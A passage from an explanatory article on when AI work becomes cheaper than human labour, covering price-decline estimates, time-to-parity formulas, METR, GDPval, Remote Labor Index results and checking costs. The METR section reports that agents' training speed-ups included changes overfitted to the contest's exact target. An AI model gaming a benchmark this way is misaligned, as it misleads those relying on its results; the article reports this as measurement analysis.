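| Epoch AI, 2025 study | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A full test run on a best-value model | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | Answers from the cheapest model with a given score | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | Tasks at a given level of ability | About 30-fold |
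| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | Tokens, averaged over the market | 1.7-fold |

For cost parity, the price of the cheapest capable model is the more relevant measure, because an employer needs only one AI that can do the job. The price per answer is also closer to the price of work than the price per token is. Both points favour the estimates that prices have recently fallen roughly 5- to 13-fold a year, at least for work that resembles the tests.

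### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that over the same period, the cost of running their three tests on the best-scoring model available grew 3- to 18-fold a year. The exact rates are uncertain because only five to seven models set a record on each test.

The two trends are compatible because they describe different purchases. For example, the best model might score 60% on a test and cost $1 to run. A year later, a new model might score 80% and cost $5, while a smaller one scores 60% and costs 10 cents. The price of a 60% score would have fallen tenfold, but the price of using the best model would have risen fivefold. The best model's price rises when a higher score requires so many more tokens or such a large model that the extra computation outweighs the savings on each FLOP.

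Part of the progress in test scores therefore comes from higher spending. On the science test, record scores improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for price. The difference was only 12% for software and 14% for mathematics, perhaps because developers improved those skills mainly through extra training, which does not directly raise running costs.

Small improvements in the most capable models can be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 66 on an index of AI ability and cost $3.69 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and, judging by the price ratios in the report, cost about $1.05 per task. Fable 5.1 therefore cost about 3.5 times as much per task for a score five points higher.

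This matters for parity because the first general AI will probably be the best model of its day. Suppose the best model now costs $10 an hour and the price of the best model triples each year. General AI would then start at $810 an hour if it arrives in four years, or about $66,000 if it arrives in eight. If its price then fell tenfold a year, it would reach $25 an hour in about 18 months in the first case and almost three and a half years in the second. The cost of running the best model could not rise 18-fold a year for long, because it would go from $10 to more than $1 million an hour in four years and few customers would pay that.

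### From $1,000 an hour to $25

In his 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Steve Newman based the tenfold fall in price every two years on two trends. Hardware that improves 27% a year gives a factor of 1.6 over two years, and algorithms that become twice as efficient every nine months give a further factor of 6.3.

Newman took his estimate of algorithmic progress from research on training image-recognition models and applied it to the cost of running general AI. The later measurements of language models nevertheless support his rate of about 3.2-fold a year, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone.

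For any starting price and rate, the delay between capability and parity is:

**years of delay = log(starting price / target price) / log(yearly fall)**

An AI that costs $1,000 an hour must become 40 times cheaper to meet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's limit of $25 an hour. The table also shows the delay for an AI that starts at $100,000 an hour.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | From $1,000 to $25 | From $100,000 to $25 |
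|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27-fold | Hardware only, 27% more computation per dollar | 15 years | 35 years |
| 1.37-fold | Hardware only, if its price falls 27% a year | 12 years | 26 years |
| 3-fold | Algorithms only | 3.4 years | 7.5 years |
| 4-fold | Algorithms and hardware, cautious estimate | 2.7 years | 6 years |
| 10-fold | Upper end of the range in Gundlach and colleagues | 1.6 years | 3.6 years |
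| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |

The first two rows differ because one treats 27% as a gain in computation per dollar and the other treats it as a fall in price. When a dollar buys 27% more computation, the price of a given amount falls by only 21%. Newman's essay describes the trend as a falling cost, but the figures behind it are for computation per dollar, so 15 years is the better estimate.

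The fourfold annual fall in cost comes from Genewein and colleagues, who leave out competition and other effects on price. At that rate, a computing job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

The difference between a tenfold and a thirteenfold fall in price changes the delay before parity by only about two months. Whether algorithms keep improving matters far more. If they stop improving, the delay is more than a decade instead of one to three years.

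A constant rate is a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest soon after a new ability appears. If general AI followed that pattern, the fortyfold fall would take about a year. These figures leave out the cost of checking the AI's work.

A forecaster who puts cost parity 15 years away can therefore justify this in three main ways. General AI itself may be more than a decade away, the first version may be extraordinarily expensive, or prices may fall more slowly than they have recently.

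### Whether prices can keep falling

Models cannot shrink forever, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each part of a mixture-of-experts model must be above some critical size to be useful. The price of matching GPT-3's MMLU score is already falling more slowly. It fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to 20 cents in December 2023, or about 17-fold a year, and then to 7 cents by October 2024, or 3.5-fold a year.

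The effect of a minimum size on the price of general AI depends on how much computation the work requires. If the minimum were 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the computation would cost $2.50 an hour at the 2023 price, and better algorithms could deliver the whole fortyfold fall. If the work required at least 10^17 FLOP/s, better algorithms could not bring the cost below $250 an hour. Hardware that improved 1.4-fold a year would then take almost seven more years to bring it down to $25. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AI may need much more computation, and that a large share of useful work may require the larger models.

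Small models may also be more brittle, matching a large model on a test but failing on unfamiliar work. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, offers a partial check because developers cannot know its questions in advance. The price of matching GPT-4o's original rating there also fell quickly, from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to 18 cents in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. But votes on short answers are weak evidence that a small model can manage a project lasting several weeks.

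A related problem is contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and a cheap model earns a high score partly by remembering answers. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the nine tests the study could check. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32% under one method and from 40% to 29% under the method Zhu had chosen in advance. The second change is small enough to be due to chance. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that developers tune models to well-known tests but think this cannot explain the whole price decline, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

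Some of the fall may come from AI companies selling below cost. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors pay part of every customer's bill, and expected the price to fall much more slowly if the figures included the companies' losses. However, a subsidy that stays a constant share of cost lowers the price without changing how fast it falls. If sellers now charge half their computing costs, ending the subsidy would double the price once. That would delay parity with human labour by less than four months if prices fall tenfold a year, or about eight months if they fall threefold.

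A growing subsidy would make costs appear to fall faster than they did. If it rose from nothing to half the cost over three years, it would multiply the apparent yearly fall by 1.26, so a true fall of about tenfold would look like thirteenfold. Open-weight models provide another check, because the many companies that sell access to them have less reason to accept long-term losses. The price of reaching a given score with the best-value open models still fell about 4.6-fold a year.

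Chips are far from their physical limits. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer could do 10^15 FLOP/s on about three millionths of a watt, whereas an H100 and its cooling use around a kilowatt. Engineering and cost are likely to slow progress long before chips reach those limits. Newman thought in 2023 that the traditional gains from shrinking transistors were ending.

Electricity limits the fall in price sooner, as it did for the machine that needs 10^21 FLOP/s. A machine that costs $1,000 an hour at the 2023 price uses 400 H100s, and their electricity alone costs about $40 an hour. For the machine to cost $25 an hour, chips must use less energy per FLOP or the AI must need fewer FLOP. A shortage of chips could also keep rental prices high even as the technology improves.

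## What AI work costs today compared with people

In 2025, having an AI model do an hour's worth of human software work cost between 40 cents and $350, depending on the model and the length of the task. These figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). Ord thought that almost nobody was asking what it costs to run AI on the long tasks that make headlines.

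### Ord's hourly costs

METR reports each model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time. Ord turned this into an hourly price:

**hourly cost = cost of running the model on a task at its 50% time horizon / hours a person needs for that task**

How quickly the model itself finishes makes no difference.

Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, showing how each model's time horizon grows as the model uses more tokens, priced in dollars. METR's total spending on each model was unsuitable because METR keeps running a model long after its performance has stopped improving. On each curve, Ord found the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, 10% more spending lengthens the tasks a model can do by more than 10%. Beyond it, the gain is less than 10%, and eventually the curve becomes nearly flat. The human line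 on the chart is almost straight because an engineer charges about eight times as much for eight hours as for one.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | About the same |
| Grok 4, from xAI | $0.40 | $13 where its curve starts to flatten |
| o3, from OpenAI | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240, compared with about $10 for a 45-minute task. That is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

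At a model's time horizon, half of all attempts fail, so each successful hour of work costs twice as much as each attempted hour. That is $700 for o3 and $240 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks, not including the cost of checking the work. Grok 4 would still cost only $26 at the point where its curve starts to flatten, about a fifth of what the engineer costs.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best AI work is rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from rising spending per task, and new models will increasingly be able to do work that is too expensive to be worth giving them. Ord compares this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do at great expense but not what is practical.

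Ord lists several weaknesses in the analysis. It covers few models, has no fitted trend lines, and doesn't plot hourly cost against release date. Some models give their answer only at the last moment, which distorts the ends of their curves. METR also estimated the OpenAI prices from those of an older model, o1, and Ord suspects they are several times too high. If they are three times too high, o3 at its full horizon cost about $117 an hour, roughly the same as the engineer. The comparison with human pay is therefore uncertain. The steep rise within each curve is more reliable, because a uniform error in GPT-5's price wouldn't change the ratio between the costs of its longer and shorter tasks.

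### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who had worked on Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, responded to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). The response mainly addresses another of Ord's essays, which argued that recent training methods improve models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so every improvement raises the cost of each use. Denain accepts much of this but doubts that the cost stays high, because every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, and the analysis therefore misses how cheaply later models do the same work.

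In Denain's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. At that rate, a job that AI first does for $50,000 could cost $500 to $2,000 two years later. Denain concedes that the decline may slow.

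The two positions are compatible, since Ord also expects prices to fall after a model's release, but they differ over how long buyers will have to wait. Suppose the best models cost the same per hour as people today, and each year's advance triples that cost. Work that AI can first do a year from now would then start at three times the human price and take six to eight months to fall to that price. Work that AI can first do two years from now would start at nine times the human price and take about twice as long. The length of tasks that AI can do at human cost would still grow, but only 60% to 70% as fast as METR's trend suggests.

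The newest models do not all fit Ord's pattern. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it reported results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. It also beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The comparison with Fable is uneven, because OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting and Astra at a lower one, and Fable's score covers 113 tasks instead of 122. Even so, the cost of similar work can differ severalfold between two of the best models of the same month, so no single figure represents the price of AI labour.

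### METR's expenditure horizon

Ord's method gives a price for tasks that an AI either completes or fails. But in research and engineering, more money often buys a better result. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure for this kind of work, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent (a model that works on its own with software tools) achieve the same improvement. If an agent's horizon is $3,000, the agent achieves more than a person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

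METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two of the most successful contestants about six of their records. The six records took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, so each 1% took about 14 hours. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then corrected the result because the model's estimates were too low. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which costs $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

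METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, and up to five days to improve on the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their expenditure horizon was $0. The other four, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster over its whole run. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made training 4% faster.

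METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. The agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, most of them new combinations of a few settings. People also spend most of their time on ideas that fail, but they keep finding new kinds of improvement. Over the range METR studied, each 1% improvement took them about the same effort.

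Cheaper computing would have helped the agents little, even though experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its set-up wasted much of that. A person can match a 1.5% speed-up for $3,750, so without better ideas Opus 4.8's horizon could not have gone above $3,750, even if its computing had been free.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

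| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort. One contestant spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that contestants reported. Counting these extra hours would raise the agents' horizons considerably.

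Another bias favours the agents, because their speed-ups include changes that the contest's maintainer would have rejected as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. If we count only those changes, Opus 4.8 did work for $10,000 that a person would have done for about $2,250.

These results are already out of date for the best models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. In one of Anthropic's trials, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, which an agent that ran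 out of ideas early could not have done. Comparing this with METR's results would require knowing what the trial cost and how much a team of engineers could have built for the same money.

If agents come to outperform people at every budget, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will no longer exist. AI would then have passed cost parity for that kind of work.

### Tests on professional work

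Software and model training suit AI unusually well, so several groups have tested it on a wider range of jobs. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and expert graders compared the results without knowing which came from a model, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

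Scores rose quickly. In September 2025 Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, ahead of GPT-5, and o3 reached 34.1% (full ranking in TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026. OpenAI has since built a second version of the test with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points more on it than its predecessor and used 22% fewer output tokens.

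At a 50% success rate, the costs Patwardhan and colleagues measured for GPT-5 imply about $174 per accepted task, including expert review, compared with $361 for the human expert. AI has therefore probably been cheaper than experts on tasks like these since early 2026 at the latest.

But the tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean AI could do the whole job. Each task comes with the files and instructions it needs, whereas at work someone has to find out what the client wants and which files matter.

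### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete projects that freelancers had already done for pay. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 of them, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The index excludes projects that involve physical work or dealing with clients. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. That is less than half the average hourly cost of an American private-sector employee.

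Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the summer of 2026, with Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

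The Center for AI Safety capped computing costs at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. These limits allow a rough test of cost parity. Trying the AI first saves money only if an attempt costs less than the freelancer's price multiplied by the AI's chance of success. The last column uses the average price of $632.60 and assumes that the AI is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects.

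| Model | Projects accepted | Spending limit per project | Limit divided by success rate | Most an attempt can cost and still save money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 | $40 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 | $53 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 | $100 |

The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them, so actual costs were lower. All three models may therefore have been close to breaking even on computing costs alone. Including the cost of checking would make the result worse, because a person has to open and examine the files. In one case GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished.

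Computing is also a much larger share of the cost here than for GPT-5 on GDPval. Some of the extra money pays for a second agent that criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out.

Scale Labs publishes its own measure of cost savings, but it counts a failed project as saving nothing. An employer who pays for a failed attempt and then hires a freelancer has spent more than if they had hired the freelancer from the start. This omission matters because success rates are so low that most of the money spent on AI attempts goes to failures.

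The index also gives reason not to apply Ord's method to all work. Models fail more often on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but their success rate on the freelance projects did not fall as the time a person needed increased. They failed at some quick jobs, such as writing down music by ear, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that takes people hours. A 50% time horizon, and any hourly cost based on it, therefore means little for such a mix of work.

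### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has gone further and tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand over three tasks:

- **Rebuilding the web page for the *GATE* economic model.** Claude Code produced a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's.
- **Writing an article from supplied data.** After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Opus 4.5's draft still had so many errors that the researcher preferred to start again.
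- **Copying a finished article to two websites.** This takes a person about two hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one site but invented the footnotes.

The researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of being able to do each task by the end of 2026, and estimated that the chance would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

A larger test followed in October. According to *Kelly Hong*, Epoch AI's page on the researcher who led the test, leading models did well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts of the work. Epoch AI's staff graded the results by hand against their own standards. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability.

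These tasks come from one small research organisation, Epoch AI, so the result may not hold for accountants or lawyers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a set of legal assignments more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 at about a sixth of the cost, so each pass cost at most a twelfth as much. But price won't matter for the open-ended parts of Epoch AI's work until AI can do them.

### Company AI bills

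In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said of his team that "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Landymore, in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, also reports that Uber's engineers had already spent the company's entire 2026 AI budget, and that some heavy users elsewhere ran up monthly bills of more than $150,000. Many readers took these reports as evidence that AI costs more than people.

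A large bill for AI agents can come from buying a lot of cheap work. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and runs agents that cost another $200 an hour, twice the engineer's pay. If the agents produce ten hours' worth of accepted work in that hour, each hour's worth costs $20, a fifth of the engineer's rate. If they produce half an hour's worth for the same $200, the work costs $400 an hour.

Catanzaro's team is also a special case because, as Tom's Hardware's *Talent over tokens* points out, it builds AI models, which takes a great deal of computing however few people are involved. Anthropic is a special case for the same reason. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz estimates in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (2026) that the company will spend about $10 billion on computing in 2026, or $2 million per employee, and puts this at 2.3 times its payroll. That money pays for training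 and running models, which is Anthropic's business, so the estimate doesn't show what the company pays for AI to do its employees' work.

Uber's case shows only that its engineers used more AI than the company had planned for. Falling prices can cause this, because people find more uses for something when it gets cheaper.

Figures from June 2026 suggest that very large AI bills are rare. In data from the payments company Ramp, the median company spent $11.38 per employee a month (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). Even the top 1%, at $7,500 a month, spend $90,000 a year per employee, about 40% of the $224,000 that Tunguz gives as the full cost of a senior software engineer. In the spring, Anthropic told customers to expect about $13 per developer for each day of use, up from $6.

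High spending doesn't prove good value either. Meta bases part of its performance reviews on how much employees use AI, and some engineers compete to use the most tokens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be alarmed if an engineer paid $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. That engineer would have to get at least one and a half times as much done for the tokens to pay for themselves, and token spending doesn't measure output.

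## How failures, checking and partial automation change the comparison

AI agents cost more per hour on long tasks partly because they fail at them more often. With a model of how failures build up, one can calculate the longest task an agent can do for less than a person would charge, and how much longer that task could be if computing were cheaper.

### Ord's half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life, h, and its chance of completing a task of t hours is:

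**chance of success = (1/2)^(t/h)**

An agent with a half-life of two hours completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of steps, that one failed step ruins the whole task, and that current agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. This would explain why an agent that can do a one-day task is less likely to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting each day's work right, it has only a 25% chance of getting both days right.

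The model implies that agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. An agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a third as long as its half-life, 90% on tasks a seventh as long, and 99% on tasks a seventieth as long. For a half-life of two hours, these lengths are 39 minutes, 18 minutes and less than two minutes. METR had found that the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

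### The longest task at human cost

Suppose a checker catches every failure, and the agent starts again until an attempt passes. Let c be the computing cost for each hour of the task, w the human wage, and v the checking time as a share of the time a person would need to do the task. One attempt costs t × (c + vw), and the agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. A person costs t × w. Dividing both sides by t gives the condition for parity:

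**(c + vw) × 2^(t/h) ≤ w**

Solving for t gives the longest task on which the agent is no more expensive than the person:

**longest task = h × log₂(w / (c + vw))**

The table uses a wage of $120 an hour and a half-life of two hours. The 27% in the last row is the checking time experts needed in OpenAI's GDPval.

| Checking time | Computing per hour of task | Cost of an attempted hour | Longest task at parity |
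|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 | $4 | 9.8 hours |
| 10% | $4 | $16 | 5.8 hours |
| 10% | Free | $12 | 6.6 hours |
| 27% | $4 | $36.40 | 3.4 hours |

With 10% checking, an agent at the 5.8-hour limit succeeds about 13% of the time. It needs 7.5 attempts on average, at $93 each, so the total is about $700, the same as the person costs.

Cheaper computing extends the limit only slightly, because each additional half-life of task length doubles the number of attempts. Halving the price of computing adds only two hours if checking takes no time, and even free computing adds less than one hour if checking takes 10% of human time. Doubling the half-life helps far more, because it doubles the limit.

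A two-hour half-life is now much too short for software. In the spring of 2026, the best models became able to complete tasks of more than three hours 80% of the time, which in Ord's model means a half-life of a little over nine hours. With the same prices and 10% checking, the limit becomes about 27 hours. A month-long project, or 160 hours of human work, would need a half-life of 55 hours. If half-lives keep doubling every seven months, agents would reach that in late 2027, about 18 months after they reached nine hours.

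### When the assumptions fail

The limit applies only to work that must succeed or fail as a whole. With 10% checking and a two-hour half-life, a 12-hour task costs more than $1,000 per hour of accepted work if the agent must do it in one go. If the employer can divide it into six two-hour pieces and check each one, the cost falls to $32 an hour. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) also includes the cost of handing work from one piece to the next. For an agent with a five-hour half-life, splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight pieces cuts the cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times. Work such as strategic planning is harder to split because each part depends on the others.

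The model also assigns no value to a failed attempt. Stakenborg notes that in practice a person can often finish an agent's incomplete work faster than they could do the task from scratch. But checkers miss some failures, and the formula leaves out the cost of those failures.

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the curve:

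**chance of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)**

Setting k to 1 gives the original model. When k is below 1, the success rate falls more slowly on tasks longer than the half-life but is lower on shorter ones. Hamilton's estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, and his estimate for people is 0.37. Lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the longest task at parity in the example from 5.8 to 12 hours with 10% checking, and from 9.8 to 28 hours with free checking.

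METR's measurements support a value of k below 1. The original model predicts that the 80% task length is about a third of the 50% length, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was between a sixth and a quarter, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

The revision shortens the tasks that AI can complete with very high reliability. With k at 0.6 and a two-hour half-life, the task length at which AI succeeds 99% of the time falls from less than two minutes to about six seconds. But another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% length 20 times as long as Hamilton's, so Ord considers these lengths deeply uncertain.

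Even a k below 1 does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curve can appear if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. The long tasks that agents complete are then mostly the easy ones. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao's estimates from such runs suggest that the risk of failure may even rise during a task, though in METR's newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

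Repeated runs also cast doubt on the assumption that retries are independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the retry formula gives $32 per accepted hour with 10% checking. But an employer who kept retrying the other half would pay forever and get nothing. If a person instead takes over each task after the agent's first failure, the average cost is $76 an hour. The break-even success rate is the same under both procedures, so the parity condition holds even if retries are useless.

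### Evidence that success falls slowly with length

Outside software, long tasks may not be much harder for AI than short ones. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on about 12,000 examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 means that the answer meets the task's minimum requirements and a manager would accept it without edits.

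The models reached that standard 60% of the time. Making a task ten times as long lowers that average by only about 6.6 percentage points. The half-life model would predict a fall from 60% to 0.6%, because the model would have to get through ten stretches of the original length in a row without failing. METR's tasks fall between these two results. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their own type of curve to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep as in their own data, enough to cut a 60% success rate to about 34% on a task ten times as long.

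Because the curve is so flat, task length hardly affects parity. If the human wage is $120 an hour, computing costs $4 an hour and checking takes 10% of the time a human would need for the task, the agent breaks even at a 13% success rate. Its success rate stays well above that across the study's range of durations. At a 60% success rate, checking could take up to 57% of the human's time before the agent lost its cost advantage.

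But a flat curve also makes it harder to achieve high reliability by giving AI shorter tasks. During the study period, even the best models were predicted to reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about five minutes. Dividing a long job into short pieces would therefore help much less than in the half-life model. Improvement has to come from better models, and Mertens and colleagues find that newer models raise success rates by about the same amount at every task length. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most of the tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, or 78% to 91% if the work has to be better than an average worker's. They regard this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing may slow.

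The study's tasks were easier for AI than the jobs they came from. An earlier model, GPT-4, had selected them as tasks where AI could save at least 10% of the time. Each prompt contained all the information needed, the models could not open files or ask questions, and answers were limited to 700 words. Fitting a 20-hour task to these rules may remove much of the work that makes it take 20 hours. Mertens and colleagues do rule out errors in the reported durations as a simple explanation for the flat curve, because the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to account for the difference from METR.

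Agents' success rates did not fall with project length on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects either, although even the best agent failed at most of them. Length is evidently a poor measure of difficulty across different kinds of work, so a forecaster can't apply a half-life measured on software tasks to the whole economy.

### Why checking may become the main cost

In the example with 10% checking, the checker already costs $12 of the $16 spent on each attempted hour. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the checker's share rises from 75% to 97%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this difference. In simplified form, their two costs are:

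**cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show / expert's experience**

The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, whereas a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people can recognise a mistake sooner, but they earn more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking becomes more expensive.

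The theory fits the order in which people adopted AI. They first used it for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds. The theory also predicts a growing amount of work that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI for such work anyway and pass some of the risk on to others. An employer who skips the checks may appear to have reached cost parity while undetected errors build up.

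The theory includes no measured checking costs, and checking may become cheaper than it assumes. Software can take over some of the work, as automated tests already do for code. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on one AI to check another, because both may miss the same errors, but a second AI can save an expert time even if it doesn't catch every error.

Errors in human work can also be slow to appear. Employers rely on track records and occasional reviews rather than waiting ten years to find out whether an investment manager was right before they pay a salary. They could come to trust an AI system with a long enough record in a similar way. Only the checking AI needs beyond what a person's work would get counts against it. If that extra checking fell from 10% to 2% of human time, the longest task at parity in the first example would rise from 5.8 to 8.5 hours, a larger gain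 than free computing would bring.

### Why automating part of a task can be cheaper

An employer can split a task between an AI and a person. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses how accurate its AI system should be and pays people to do what the system can't. Good accuracy is fairly cheap to reach, but each further improvement takes much more data and computing than the last. At some point, more accuracy costs more than the labour it saves.

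Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for a type of work. A system that handles 80% of it costs $20,000, one that handles 95% costs $60,000, and one that handles all of it costs $200,000. The table shows each company's total cost, including the remaining labour, when it pays for the system alone and when it shares the system with others.

| Share automated | One company | Ten companies sharing | A hundred companies sharing |
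|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | **$40,000** | $22,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $65,000 | **$11,000** | $5,600 |
| All | $200,000 | $20,000 | **$2,000** |

A company acting alone does best to automate 80% of the work. Full automation would cost it twice as much as human labour, so by that test AI has not reached parity, even though it already does most of the work. If a hundred companies share the cost, full automation is the cheapest option.

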